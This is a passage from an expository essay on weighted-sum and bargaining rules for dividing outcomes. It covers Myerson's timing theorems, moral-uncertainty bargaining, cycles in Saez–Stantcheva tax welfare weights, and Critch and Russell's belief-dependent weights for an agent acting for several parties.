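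Under Myerson's first theorem, a linear rule that always selects efficient outcomes must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum of utilities with the same weights for every set. If the rule used different weights on two sets, waiting to see which set arises could lead to an inefficient plan, as in the argument about efficient plans. Deciding in advance would then lead to the same expected utilities, by linearity, so the rule would select an inefficient outcome from the averaged set.

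Myerson's result gives defenders of fixed weights an argument that Harsanyi's theorem did not, because it doesn't assume a single ranking that covers every set of options. It starts from separate choices on separate sets and connects them through a condition on timing. Anyone who rejects fixed weights but wants efficient outcomes must therefore accept that the timing of the decision can matter.

At 1:1, every efficient outcome on frontier A has the same total, so the weights alone don't select one. For two people, Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) show in *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* that if we require only that no other outcome be better for both, the linear rules are exactly the utilitarian ones with what they call "egalitarian tie-breaking". Choosing the midpoint of the tied outcomes is linear, because the midpoint of the average of two lines is the average of their midpoints.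 Favouring Ann on some sets and Ben on others, with no system, would not be linear.

### When deciding early helps everyone

Myerson's second theorem replaces linearity with a weaker condition, concavity. Under a concave rule, deciding in advance gives each person at least as much expected utility as waiting. If the rule also selects efficient outcomes and satisfies contraction consistency, it must be either utilitarian or egalitarian.

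The rule that gives Ann and Ben the largest equal utilities possible shows how concavity differs from linearity. It selects (5, 5) on A and (8, 8) on B, so each person expects 6.5 if the arbitrator waits to see which comes up. If she decides in advance, she can give each of them an expected 8, but only by giving Ben all 10 units if A comes up, and Ann 16 and Ben 6 if B comes up. An arbitrator who cares about equality then has to divide unequally in either case, because she promised equal expectations.

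The Nash solution is efficient and satisfies contraction consistency, but it is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian in Myerson's sense, so it must violate concavity. Suppose frontier A stays the same but B is replaced by a case with only one possible agreement, worth 5 to Ann and 1 to Ben. If the arbitrator waits, the expected utilities are (5, 3). If she decides in advance, she compensates Ben for his low payoff in the second case by giving him 7 of the 10 units on A, and the expected utilities are (4, 4). This raises the product of expected utilities from 15 to 16 but makes Ann worse off, so Ann wants the arbitrator to wait and Ben wants her to decide in advance.

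### Ignoring the units of utility

Myerson's fixed weights depend on the units of utility. Baris (2018), in *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency*, adapts the idea to rules that don't depend on those units. He keeps three of Nash's conditions (efficiency, symmetry and indifference to units) and replaces contraction consistency with a condition called weak linearity. Only the relative utilitarian solution satisfies all four. Peitler explains the new condition as a form of consistency over time. An arbitrator who doesn't know which bargain will arise plans an outcome for each one, and the expected utilities of these outcomes must be the solution to the averaged bargain.

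This can't hold for every pair of bargains. The relative utilitarian solution implies weights of 1:1 on A and 1:4 on B, and all the efficient outcomes tie in each bargain. If the arbitrator picks the midpoint of the tied outcomes both times, she gets (12.5, 5), the same inefficient plan as under the Nash solution. If she applies the rule once, to the averaged set, she gets (20, 5). Timing makes no difference when people's largest possible gains are in the same ratio in every bargain, because the weights are then the same too.

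Pivato proves that, under certain conditions, the rule still gives each person the highest expected utility of any rule that doesn't depend on the units used to measure utility. In the forum post *Gains from trade* (2013), the researcher Stuart Armstrong gives an informal argument for a related rule that also adds up rescaled gains. Suppose two people are as likely to face a given bargain as its mirror image, in which they swap positions. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them the same rescaled gain, h, in both bargains. A rule that maximises the sum gives one person x and the other y in the first bargain and the reverse in the second, so each expects (x + y)/2. This is at least h, because (h, h) was also available.

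We can check this with the options x = (10, 0), y = (0, 10), c = (6, 6) and z = (9, 4), and a mirror image in which (4, 9) replaces z. If the two cases are equally likely, each person expects 6 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, 6.25 under the Nash solution and 6.5 under the relative utilitarian one. But Armstrong's argument depends heavily on this symmetry. Someone who expects to be usually in the weaker position has no reason to accept losses now in return for gains that will rarely come.

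### Jenny's two decisions

The cost of separate decisions also arises when nothing is random and the parties are moral theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who has to make two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She thinks two theories are equally likely to be true. A utilitarian theory slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. A common-sense theory slightly favours helping the homeless and strongly opposes killing. The table gives the value of each combination, with the utilitarian theory first:

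| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny treats the choices separately, the theories rank the two options in opposite orders each time, and with only two options neither theory's preference counts as stronger. The Nash solution is therefore to toss a coin for each choice, if she measures gains from each theory's worst option. Two tosses make all four combinations equally likely, and their average value is (0, 0). If she treats the choices as a single decision, the Nash solution is to let two die and reduce extinction risk. This combination is worth (9, 9) because it follows each theory on the choice to which that theory assigns higher stakes.

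Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. Nobody can use a model that covers every decision Jenny will ever make, so any practical method has to work on smaller sets of decisions. Since there is no privileged way to divide up her decisions, the method should give roughly the same answers for many different divisions, but the Nash solution does not.

A weighted sum passes this test if the two choices are separate according to both theories. With weights of 1:1, letting two die is worse by 1 on the utilitarian theory and better by 19 on the common-sense theory, so Jenny should let them die. Reducing extinction risk is better by 19 on the utilitarian theory and worse by 1 on the common-sense theory, so she should do that too. She reaches (9, 9) without considering the choices together.

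But Jenny has to keep the same units for both choices. If she rescaled each theory from 0 to 1 within each pair of options, the gains of 1 and 19 would all become 1, and the options in each pair would tie. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that their problem has no direct analogue for weighted sums, which is right for fixed weights. But if Jenny recalculates the weights for each small menu, she loses the same information as she would with the Nash solution.

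### Making the decision larger

Defenders of bargaining have replied in two ways. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) says the problem shows only that decisions are complicated in practice, as they are even for someone with no moral doubts. He imagines a student who is unsure whether to prioritize poverty or the risks of AI, and who must choose both a career and where to donate. If she splits each in proportion to her confidence in the two views, she may end up with two half-careers and little success in either. If the two views bargained over both choices together, they might agree on a career in one cause and larger donations to the other.

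The example supports bargaining over larger packages, but it doesn't show how the student should choose when she can't foresee the rest of the package. If her weights were fixed, she could apply them to her career choice today and to the donations in ten years.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, give a rule for how much to treat as a single decision. In their view, which they call decisionism, a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Almost anyone could decide now on any of Jenny's four combinations, so she should treat the two choices as one. In their version of bargaining, if the theories make no deal, each has a chance of controlling the decision equal to Jenny's confidence in it. The utilitarian theory would then choose (10, −10) and the common-sense theory (−10, 10), for an average of (0, 0). Both gain 9 by agreeing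 on (9, 9).

This is a reasonable answer for Jenny, who knows about both choices at the start. It works less well if she learns about the money only after deciding whether to kill. Unless she had thought to make a conditional plan, she is back to tossing coins. Her moral compromise would then depend on her foresight and on the order in which she learned of her choices. Kaczmarek and colleagues also leave open exactly what it takes to be able to decide on something, so their rule is not yet precise.

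In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of the weighted sum. In the version published in 2024, as quoted by Kaczmarek and colleagues, they judged bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

### All or nothing

Fixed weights have a drawback too, because a small change in them can reverse the outcome. On a straight frontier such as A, raising Ann's weight from 0.99 to 1.01 times Ben's moves all 10 units from him to her. Nobody can compare utilities between people to within 2%, so nobody can justify the difference that decides who gets the units.

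Kaczmarek and colleagues give an example with a fortune. Jane is unsure whether to fund deworming pills for children abroad or soup kitchens near home. One theory values each dollar for deworming five times as much as a dollar for soup kitchens, and the other theory does the reverse. If she is 60% confident in the first theory and spends d% of her money on deworming, the expected value is

0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d.

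This is highest when deworming gets everything. Deworming would still get everything at 51% confidence, but nothing at 49%. Kaczmarek and colleagues think Jane should divide the money in proportion to her confidence, as some large donors appear to do.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that the Nash solution captures what attracts people to splitting. When value is proportional to spending, a 60:40 split is no better under that solution than a lottery with those odds that gives the whole sum to one cause. Few people who want to split the money would be just as happy with the lottery. They may believe that the first dollars given to a cause do more good than later ones, in which case the frontier is curved and maximizing a weighted sum would also lead to splitting.

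Armstrong's post led to a similar dispute about wealth. His rule sets each person's weight at one over what they would gain by controlling the other's decisions. Suppose Ann has $51,000, Ben has $49,000, and each values every dollar equally. Ann would gain $49,000 from control and Ben $51,000, so Ann's weight is slightly larger and she gets all $100,000. Wei Dai pointed out in a comment that a slight change in their holdings would give everything to Ben instead. Another commenter added that people would then refuse gifts. If someone offered Ann $1,000 and Ben $5,000, Ben would become richer than Ann and take everything. Ann would therefore turn the offer down, even though it would leave both of them with more before the bargain.

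The problem of the refused gift arises because the weights depend on current holdings. Ann could accept the gift safely if she and Ben fixed the weights before the offer. But Wei Dai's objection applies to any weighted sum on a straight frontier. Armstrong replied that someone who maximises expected utility should not mind ending up at one end, because her utility function already reflects her dislike of risk. He added that straight stretches should be short in practice, since most things become less valuable as people get more of them.

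The exact weights also matter less when there are many decisions. On A and B together, any ratio of weights from just above 1:4 to just below 1:1 gives the same plan, so Ann and Ben need only a rough comparison. If they faced a hundred frontiers with different exchange rates, a small change in the weights would switch the outcome only on the few whose rates lay between the old and new ratios. The jumps matter most when one decision is far larger than the rest, as it is for Jane.

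### Reasons to walk away

The plan worth (20, 5) gives Ann nothing if A comes up. She would then lose nothing by walking away, and she might get 5 if she could force a new bargain. Ben is in the same position if B comes up. Each accepted the plan for what they might win, and whoever loses the toss has no further reason to keep to it.

Suppose Ann and Ben could each leave at any time and get a fallback of 1. To keep them both, the plan must give each person at least 1 in each case. With weights between 1:4 and 1:1, the best plan is then (1, 9) on A and (36, 1) on B, an average of (18.5, 5). Each further unit added to both fallbacks lowers Ann's expected utility by 1.5 and leaves Ben's at 5. When both fallbacks reach 5, only (5, 5) is left on A and the plan gives (20, 5) on B, so the average is (12.5, 5) and the advance agreement does no better than the case-by-case Nash solution. The married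 couples who kept their old weights until one spouse would rather leave were in the middle of this range.

Armstrong's rule goes further, because it allows deals that leave someone worse off than with no deal. If the best available outcome is worth 1/2 to one person and −1/4 to the other, the rule selects it. He considered ruling out such losses, but that would also rule out the gains. Someone who is equally likely to be on either side expects 1/8 from accepting these deals and 0 from refusing them. This is a good reason to sign up beforehand, but it doesn't give the person who has just lost 1/4 a reason to stay unless something holds them to the agreement.

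Future dealings can do so. Plant imagines two moral views that must share a person's decisions about what to eat and what to do for charity. The stronger view could get its way over today's meal, but the other would then refuse to cooperate when the stronger view needed its help. Likewise, if Ann expects many more bargains with Ben, she could lose 40 units the next time B comes up if she walks out on A. The threat is weaker if she expects few bargains, or expects most of them to be like A.

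Payments between the parties can remove the problem. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, a forum post, notes that when people have enough of some resource to pay for any move between the available outcomes, the Pareto frontier becomes completely flat. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions then both maximise the total surplus and split it equally.

Suppose Ann and Ben can pay each other in money, and that a payment that lowers one's utility by a unit always raises the other's by a unit. On A they still share 10, so each gets 5. On B Ann takes the outcome worth 40 to her and pays Ben 20, so each gets 20. The average is (12.5, 12.5), and the Nash solution selects the same point if the arbitrator applies it once in advance. The two methods agree because, with these payments, both frontiers have the same slope, so the implied weights are 1:1 in both cases. Both people get something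 however the toss falls, and nothing is lost if the arbitrator waits for it. But this requires Ann to have enough money to pay Ben, and the value of money to her, relative to its value to him, to be the same in both cases. If a payment of 20 units would ruin her, the frontier on B bends again and the timing of the decision matters.

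## Cycles when weights depend on the current position

A decision-maker can also let the weights depend on how well off the parties are now. She looks up the weights for the current outcome, accepts a proposed change if it raises the weighted sum of utilities, and then looks up the weights for the new outcome. Unlike weights scaled over the menu, these don't change when someone adds an option that nobody chooses. They also suit the many decisions about whether to adjust an existing arrangement.

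With three parties, the method can go badly wrong. Suppose the trust has a third beneficiary, Ann's sister Clara. The trustee gives Ann and Ben weights of 1 each. She gives Clara a weight of 1 plus Ann's current utility, because she thinks that Clara's claim grows stronger as her sister does better. The trust starts at (0, 10, 5), with Ann first, Ben second and Clara third, and the trustee considers four changes in turn:

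| Step | New outcome | Weights in force | Change in the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 11.1, 4) | 1, 1, 1 | 1.1 − 1 = 0.1 |
| 2 | (2, 9.2, 4) | 1, 1, 1 | 2 − 1.9 = 0.1 |
| 3 | (2, 6.3, 5) | 1, 1, 3 | −2.9 + 3 = 0.1 |
| 4 | (0, 8.4, 5) | 1, 1, 3 | −2 + 2.1 = 0.1 |

The trustee accepts all four changes. Ann and Clara end up where they started, and Ben has lost 1.6. She would have refused to go straight from the first outcome to the last, since that only hurts Ben. If similar changes remain available, she can repeat the cycle, and Ben loses another 1.6 each time.

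Most of the damage comes from removing one unit of Clara's utility and later restoring it. The trustee gives up the unit in step 1, when Ann has nothing and it counts for 1. In step 3, when Ann has 2 and the unit counts for 3, the trustee lowers Ben's utility by 2.9 to restore it.

Taking smaller steps wouldn't prevent the cycle. In steps 1 and 3 Ann's utility stays the same, so the weights do too. In steps 2 and 4 Clara's weight changes, but her utility doesn't. So every part of every step is an improvement at the weights that apply at that moment.

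### When local judgements fit one ranking

Let w = (w₁, w₂, w₃) be the three weights at the current outcome and h = (h₁, h₂, h₃) a small change in the three utilities. The trustee approves of the change if w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ is positive.

Suppose she also has an overall ranking, given by a smooth function W of the three utilities. The gradient ∇W lists how fast W rises with each person's utility, and a small change h raises W if ∇W·h is positive. The two tests agree on every small change only if w and ∇W point in the same direction, so that ∇W = mw for some positive number m. This number can vary between outcomes because only the ratios of the weights matter.

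We can check whether such a W exists without having to find it. The curl of w measures how the weights vary with other people's utilities:

curl w = (∂w₃/∂u₂ − ∂w₂/∂u₃, ∂w₁/∂u₃ − ∂w₃/∂u₁, ∂w₂/∂u₁ − ∂w₁/∂u₂).

1. The curl of any gradient is zero, because the order in which we differentiate W makes no difference. So if ∇W = mw, then curl(mw) = 0.
2. By the product rule, ∇m × w + m curl w = 0.
3. The vector ∇m × w is at right angles to w, so it disappears when we take the product of both sides with w. That leaves m(w·curl w) = 0.
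4. Since m is positive, w·curl w = 0.

Conversely, by Frobenius's theorem, if the weights are smooth and positive and w·curl w = 0 throughout a region, a suitable W exists near every point in it. With more than three parties, the same condition must hold for every three of them.

The trustee's weights are w = (1, 1, 1 + u₁). Their curl is (0, −1, 0), so w·curl w = −1. Because this is not zero, no overall ranking fits her judgements. The symmetry test for married couples uses a similar idea.

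If each party's weight depends only on that party's own utility, every entry of the curl is zero, however much the weights change. The weights implied by the Nash solution meet this condition, because each is one over that party's own gain. For any number of parties, these weights are the gradient of the sum of the logarithms of the gains. This sum ranks outcomes in the same order as the Nash product.

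A weight can also depend on other people's utilities. If everyone's fallback is 0, we can multiply all three Nash weights by u₁u₂u₃ to get u₂u₃, u₁u₃ and u₁u₂. Each person's weight then depends only on the other two people's utilities, but the ratios between the weights stay the same, so the trustee makes the same judgements as before.

### Why two parties are safer

For just Ann and Ben, smooth weights that depend only on their two utilities always pass the test. Adding a third party with a weight of zero lets us apply the test to w = (w₁, w₂, 0). None of these weights depends on the third party's utility, so only the last entry of the curl can be nonzero, and the test multiplies that entry by the third party's weight of zero.

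With two parties, the trustee is indifferent at each point to small moves along a line of slope −w₁/w₂. Following these slopes gives a curve through every point, and the curves never cross. Near any point, the trustee can rank the curves by how far out they lie, and every small improvement takes her to a higher one. With three parties, the small moves she is indifferent to form a flat patch at each point, and the patches may not join up into surfaces.

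The trustee still has to update the weights as she goes. At (5, 5), with fallbacks of 0, the Nash weights are 1/5 and 1/5, so moving to (10, 1) raises the weighted sum by 0.2. At (10, 1) the weights are 1/10 and 1, so moving to (2, 2) raises the sum under these new weights by 0.2. Over the two moves, Ann and Ben have lost 3 each. The product of their utilities fell from 25 to 10 and then to 4, so an arbitrator who looked at the product would have refused both moves. Here, unlike in the example with Clara, the trustee would have discovered the mistake by taking small steps and updating the weights.

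The result for two parties also fails if the weights depend on something besides utility, and economists have proposed such weights for taxation.

### Weights for judging tax reforms

In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, Saez and Stantcheva (2016) proposed a new way to judge small tax reforms. We multiply each person's gain or loss in dollars by a weight for that person, then add up the results. A tax system is optimal if no small reform that leaves revenue unchanged has a positive total. The weights apply to dollars instead of units of utility. An extra dollar usually adds less to a richer person's utility, so even a utilitarian's weights change with circumstances.

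A utilitarian derives the weights from the sum of utilities. Saez and Stantcheva instead choose them directly to reflect ideas about fairness. They write that in their approach "there is no social welfare objective primitive that the government maximizes".

In slides from 2014, Saez and Stantcheva listed what they thought the standard approach missed. It cannot take account of whether people earned their income or were lucky, or what they would have done without the tax system. It also can't capture the objection to taxing people differently because of traits such as height. If taxes had no effect on how much people worked, utilitarianism would imply complete redistribution, which many people reject. Policymakers also tend to think about reforms rather than maximising an objective.

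Under the new approach, a libertarian could give more weight to people who have already paid more tax. Someone concerned only with poverty could give equal weight to everyone below the poverty line and none to anyone above it.

The proposal is also easy to use, because it keeps the standard formula for the best marginal tax rate at a given income:

(1 − G) ÷ (1 − G + αe).

G is the average weight of people at or above that income, relative to the average for everyone. e measures how strongly earnings at that income respond to tax, and α depends on the distribution of incomes. If α is 1.5, e is 0.5 and G is 0.4, the best tax rate is about 44%. Someone who thinks high earners deserve more consideration might raise G to 0.8, which lowers the rate to about 21%. Economists can put the ethical judgment into G and estimate e and α from data. Saez and Stantcheva also proved that a policy that is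 optimal in their sense is efficient, at least compared with similar policies.

### Two tax policies that nobody minds swapping

Sher (2024), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, showed that these weights produce cycles unless they have a utilitarian structure. His example has two equally large groups, represented here by Ann and Ben, with his numbers scaled to dollars. Earning z dollars takes effort that is as bad as losing z²/120,000 dollars. The government charges each person a fixed amount plus a percentage of their earnings, and it can set the amount and percentage differently for Ann and Ben. It uses libertarian weights, so whoever pays more tax has the larger weight.

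| | Ann earns | Ann pays | Ben earns | Ben pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | $25,400 | $20,000 | $11,000 | $10,000 |
| Policy 2 | $11,000 | $10,000 | $25,400 | $20,000 |

Whoever earns more faces a marginal rate of about 58%, and the other person faces about 82%. Under both policies, what each person keeps just makes up for the effort of earning it, so both people are indifferent between the policies. Revenue is $30,000 either way. The government can also move gradually from one policy to the other without changing anyone's utility or the revenue, so the weighted sum never changes and the government must rank the two policies equally.

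Now suppose the government can also transfer a fixed $100 from Ann to Ben without affecting how much either of them works. Under policy 1, Ann pays more tax and has the larger weight, so the transfer is bad. Under policy 2, Ben has the larger weight, so it is good. But Ann and Ben are also indifferent between policy 1 with the transfer and policy 2 with the transfer. The government therefore ranks policy 2 with the transfer above policy 2, which ties with policy 1. It ranks policy 1 above policy 1 with the transfer, which ties with policy 2 with the transfer, so the ranking is a cycle.

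These cycles can cost people money. Suppose the weights are proportional to the tax each person pays, and that every transfer costs $50 to administer. Under policy 2, the government takes $150 from Ann and gives Ben $100, which it counts as an improvement because Ben's weight is twice hers. It then moves gradually to the tax rates of policy 1, adjusting the fixed charges so that neither of them gains or loses. Ann's weight is now about twice Ben's, so the government takes $150 from Ben and gives Ann $100. Both end up $50 poorer, although no step counted as a loss under the weights used at the time.

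Utilitarian weights would prevent this cycle. Ann's and Ben's utilities are the same under both policies, so a utilitarian would give them the same weights under both, and the transfer would be good both times or bad both times. It would also disappear if incomes were fixed. Paying more tax would then always make someone worse off, so the libertarian weights would be equivalent to weights that depend on utility.

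### Where the line falls

Sher calls weights structurally utilitarian if a person's weight is the same in any two situations where they are equally well off. He proves that these are exactly the weights we get by applying an increasing function to each person's utility and adding up the results. The function can differ between people with different fixed characteristics. A government could therefore favour people who are worse off, or people who grew up in poverty. But it couldn't raise someone's weight for paying more tax or working harder if they were no better or worse off overall.

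If the weights don't have this structure, there is always a cycle of four policies that raise the same revenue. In the online appendix, Sher proves this by generalising the example:

1. Find a group whose weight depends on income even when their utility stays the same.
2. Raise their marginal tax rate and adjust their fixed charge so that they are no better or worse off. They now earn less, so their weight changes.
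3. Choose a transfer between this group and another that would break even partway through that change. It is then good at one end and bad at the other.
4. Adjust a third group's taxes to keep revenue constant without making anyone in that group better or worse off.

The proof assumes that each person's weight depends only on their own consumption, income and characteristics, and that having more money doesn't change how much people work. In a 2021 draft, Sher conjectured that a similar result holds without the second assumption. The draft also shows that cycles arise when taxes depend only on income, and among arbitrarily similar policies, so keeping reforms small doesn't avoid them.

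### Does local advice need an overall ranking?

A defender of the weights can reply that we only need them to decide whether to change the current policy. Sher answers that if the current policy is not optimal, we will want to examine others, and then we will be using the weights at more than one position. The approach is also supposed to explain why one person has a larger weight than another. That explanation has consequences for many policies, and we can ask whether those consequences are consistent.

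In the first version of the paper, Sher responded to the suggestion that we need only find an optimal policy and stop. Sher argued that calling a policy optimal involves comparing it with others, so we have no reason to trust the result if those comparisons are incoherent.

I think that goes a little too far.

An outcome can be best according to the weights that apply there, even when the weights produce cycles elsewhere. The reply does not account for this. If the feasible set is convex and includes its boundary, utilities are bounded, and the weights change continuously, at least one such outcome exists. If the weights are positive, it is also efficient, so a trustee who reaches it and stops does no harm.

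But there may be several points at which the trustee would stay. Suppose Clara's weight is again 1 plus Ann's utility, and the trustee can choose (0, 10, 5), (2, 6, 6) or any lottery between them. At (0, 10, 5) the weights are all 1, and moving to (2, 6, 6) lowers the weighted sum by 1. At (2, 6, 6) the weights are 1, 1 and 3, and moving back also lowers the sum by 1, so she stays at whichever of the two she starts from.

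Adding up the small changes between the two outcomes doesn't settle which is better, because the total depends on the order of the changes. If Clara gains her unit before Ann gains anything, it counts for 1 and the total is −1. If Ann gains first, Clara's unit counts for 3 and the total is +1. A trustee with an overall ranking could also get stuck at the worse of two outcomes, but she could find out that it was worse.

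The cycles cause a different problem if the weights are meant to describe people's opinions. Saez and Stantcheva surveyed people about which families most deserved a tax break. Sher points out that a respondent may have a consistent ranking of tax policies that isn't utilitarian. Weights without a utilitarian structure must then misdescribe that person's views on some pair of policies, because the weights produce a cycle and the person's ranking doesn't.

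### Putting fairness into the objective

Sher traces the problem to a conflict between three aims. We might want to count values such as rights or desert separately from people's preferences, to treat policies as equally good when everyone is indifferent between them, and to have a consistent overall ranking. Amartya Sen gave up the second aim, and the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell gave up the first. Saez and Stantcheva's weights do not satisfy the third.

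Sher sides with Sen. He argues that if taxing people violates their rights, we should count that as a separate moral penalty instead of giving more weight to the dollars of people who have paid more tax. His suggested objective adds up people's utilities and subtracts a moral penalty for the tax each person pays, with a fixed number setting the balance between the two.

Suppose the moral cost of each person's tax is the square of the tax in thousands of dollars. Policies 1 and 2 each have a total moral cost of 400 + 100 = 500. A policy halfway between them, under which Ann and Ben each pay $15,000, has a total of 225 + 225 = 450. Both people are indifferent between all three policies, but the objective favours the middle one, and would do so even if that policy left both of them very slightly worse off. Sher accepts this as a consequence of taking rights seriously, and says that economists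 who find it unacceptable need to defend their view philosophically. He also allows that good policy might follow from principles that don't maximise anything.

Two papers from 2026 stay closer to the usual framework. Caradonna and Raines, who cite Sher, apply their common unit of utility to tax reform. They value an extra dollar for each household by how much it adds to that household's utility in this unit. Because these weights come from a sum of utilities, they can't produce a cycle, but they can rank another reform above the one that adds the most dollars.

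*Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026), on taxing people who delegate decisions to AI agents, allows for generalised weights without choosing a social welfare function. It derives the weights from a function of each person's utility and the state they are in. By Sher's test, this is consistent if the state consists of things that tax policy can't change, such as where someone grew up. If the state includes how much tax the person has paid, the cycles can return.

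## Building one agent to act for several parties

Fixed weights would prevent such cycles, so Ann and Ben might agree on a pair of weights and build a machine that applies them to everything it does for them. But if they disagree about the facts, fixed weights can leave both expecting less than they could have had. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves this and works out how the weights must change instead. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a shorter version. An agent, in their sense, is anything that follows a policy on the parties' behalf, such as a robot or a company. A policy specifies what the agent will do after each possible series of observations.

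### Weights that follow predictions

Suppose the machine will divide a cake tomorrow, after seeing the weather. Ann and Ben each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0, and neither cares whether it rains. Ann thinks the chance of rain is 0.9, Ben thinks it is 0.1, and each knows the other's estimate. Critch and Russell use the same numbers in an example where the disagreement is about the colour of the cake.

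If the machine always halves the cake, each person gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Ann when it rains and to Ben when it is dry, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second policy.

No fixed weights lead to that policy. The weather doesn't affect what cake is worth, so a machine with fixed weights faces the same choice on a wet day as on a dry one. It gives everything to Ann if her weight is more than twice Ben's, everything to Ben if his is more than twice hers, and half to each in between. If her weight is exactly twice his, halving the cake ties with giving it all to Ann, and the machine could let the weather break the tie, but Ben would never get more than half.

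We can find the weights that do work in four steps:

1. Ann and Ben choose the policy before they see the weather. If they can also pick between policies at random, the pairs of expected utilities they can reach form a convex set. Every efficient policy therefore maximises a × (Ann's expected utility) + b × (Ben's expected utility) for some weights a and b.
2. Each person calculates expected utility with their own probabilities. If Ann gets A₁ when it rains and A₂ when it is dry, and Ben gets B₁ and B₂, the total is a(0.9A₁ + 0.1A₂) + b(0.1B₁ + 0.9B₂).
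3. Grouping the terms by weather gives (0.9aA₁ + 0.1bB₁) + (0.1aA₂ + 0.9bB₂).
4. What the machine does in the rain affects only the first bracket. When it rains, the machine must therefore use weights of 0.9a for Ann and 0.1b for Ben, and when it is dry, 0.1a and 0.9b.

If the starting weights a and b are equal, the ratio becomes 9:1 after rain and 1:9 after a dry day, and the party with the larger weight gets the whole cake. Any starting ratio between 2:9 and 9:2 leads to the same policy.

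In general, the machine multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party assigned to everything the machine has observed, given the machine's actions. It also uses each party's own beliefs to estimate how well an action will serve that party. In the special case where the parties share the same beliefs, the machine multiplies every weight by the same number, so the ratios between weights never change, which gives Harsanyi's constant weights.

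### Why this is a bet

Critch and Russell compare the policy to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Whoever holds the money pays the winner, and nobody thinks the winner's interests have become more important. Similarly, rain doesn't change Ann's and Ben's utilities or the policy, which from the start gave Ann the cake if it rained. If we treat whole policies as the options, the weights a and b never change. They seem to change only when we look at one day's decision separately.

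The calculation looks like Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities given evidence. The machine acts as if a and b were the chances that Ann's or Ben's view of the world is correct. But the starting weights measure influence, so Ann's might be large because she paid for most of the machine.

How far the weights move depends on how quickly the parties' predictions converge. Suppose the machine divides a cake every day, and Ann and Ben both think each day's weather is independent of the rest. After ten days of rain, the ratio of their weights is 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1, and it would take ten dry days for Ben to get any cake again. Suppose instead they agree that it will either always rain or never rain, but disagree about which. The first wet day moves the ratio to 9 to 1, where it stays, because from then on both are certain of rain.

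### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Ann and Ben both like the bet only because they disagree about the chance of rain. Ann prefers the bet to half the cake if she thinks the chance is above two thirds, and Ben prefers it if he thinks the chance is below one third. If they agreed on the chance, whatever it was, at least one of them would rather halve the cake. The bet also produces a total utility of 30 whether or not it rains, while halving the cake produces 40.

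Economists call this spurious unanimity. As Brandl explains, Mongin argued in 1997 that a group need not respect a unanimous preference when people hold it for incompatible reasons. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler made a similar argument in 2004, using the example of two gentlemen considering a duel, each confident of winning.

Suppose the parties and the group all maximise expected utility, each with their own probabilities. Mongin showed in 1995 that if the group respects every unanimous preference, it has to adopt one party's preferences outright, unless the parties all share the same beliefs or the same utilities. Critch and Russell's machine avoids this because it doesn't have one set of probabilities and one utility function for outcomes. The rate at which it trades Ann's cake for Ben's depends on the weather, although neither of them cares about the weather.

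Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler weaken the Pareto principle so that it covers only options whose outcomes have probabilities everyone agrees on, such as a bet on a coin that both parties think is fair. The group's utility function is then a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. A machine that averaged Ann's and Ben's beliefs would put the chance of rain at 0.5. If it weighted their utilities 1:1, it would halve the cake and keep those weights whether or not it rained.

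One reply is that the parties must first want the machine. Critch imagines two nations deciding whether to build a very powerful AI system together. If a joint system looks worse to each nation than having its own, they may race to build rival systems and neglect safety. Each nation judges the offer by its own beliefs, so it is harder to get both to accept a machine that rules out bets. Someone who thinks the nations' agreement is spurious could still accept it to avoid a race.

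The theorem also assumes that Ann has heard Ben's view and has finished revising her own in response. If she learns that he is 90% sure of a dry day, for example, she ought to consider whether he has seen a forecast. This assumption answers part of the objection, because any remaining disagreement doesn't come from one of them missing what the other knows. But both papers call the assumption critical, and real negotiators may not meet it.

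A third reply comes from the discussion of *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about an AI that would serve all of humanity. The poster suggests that such an AI would have better probability estimates than anyone else, so it could respect what people would want if they knew what it knows. This works well for tomorrow's weather if the AI has a good forecast and both parties trust it, because they then have no disagreement left to bet on. Another participant doubts that it works in general, because people may start from different assumptions that evidence doesn't settle.

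The case for letting the weights change is strongest when the parties knowingly agreed to the bet and could bear to lose it. It is much weaker for a machine that acts for a whole population, because most people would never have agreed to stake their influence on a forecast, and those whose forecasts were wrong could lose nearly all of it.

### Three designs

A designer could have Ann and Ben bargain once over whole policies and then freeze the weights, except for changes due to any bets between them. The machine could instead rescale everyone's utilities for each task. Or Ann and Ben could renegotiate whenever the options change.

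Suppose they share a household robot, as in one of Critch's examples, and its options are x = (10, 0), y = (0, 10) and c = (6, 6). All three designs can start with c. Then a software update adds something nobody had foreseen, an option v that is worth 14 to Ann and nothing to Ben:

| Design | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights of 1:1 | (6, 6) | (14, 0) |
| Rescaling by the range on each menu | (6, 6) | (6, 6) |
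| Renegotiating under the Nash solution, with fallbacks of 0 | (6, 6) | (7, 5.25) |

With frozen weights, v wins by 14 to 12. With rescaling, Ann's range grows to 14, so c wins by 6/14 + 6/10, or about 1.03, to 1. Under the Nash solution, the robot chooses v with probability 1/8 and c otherwise.

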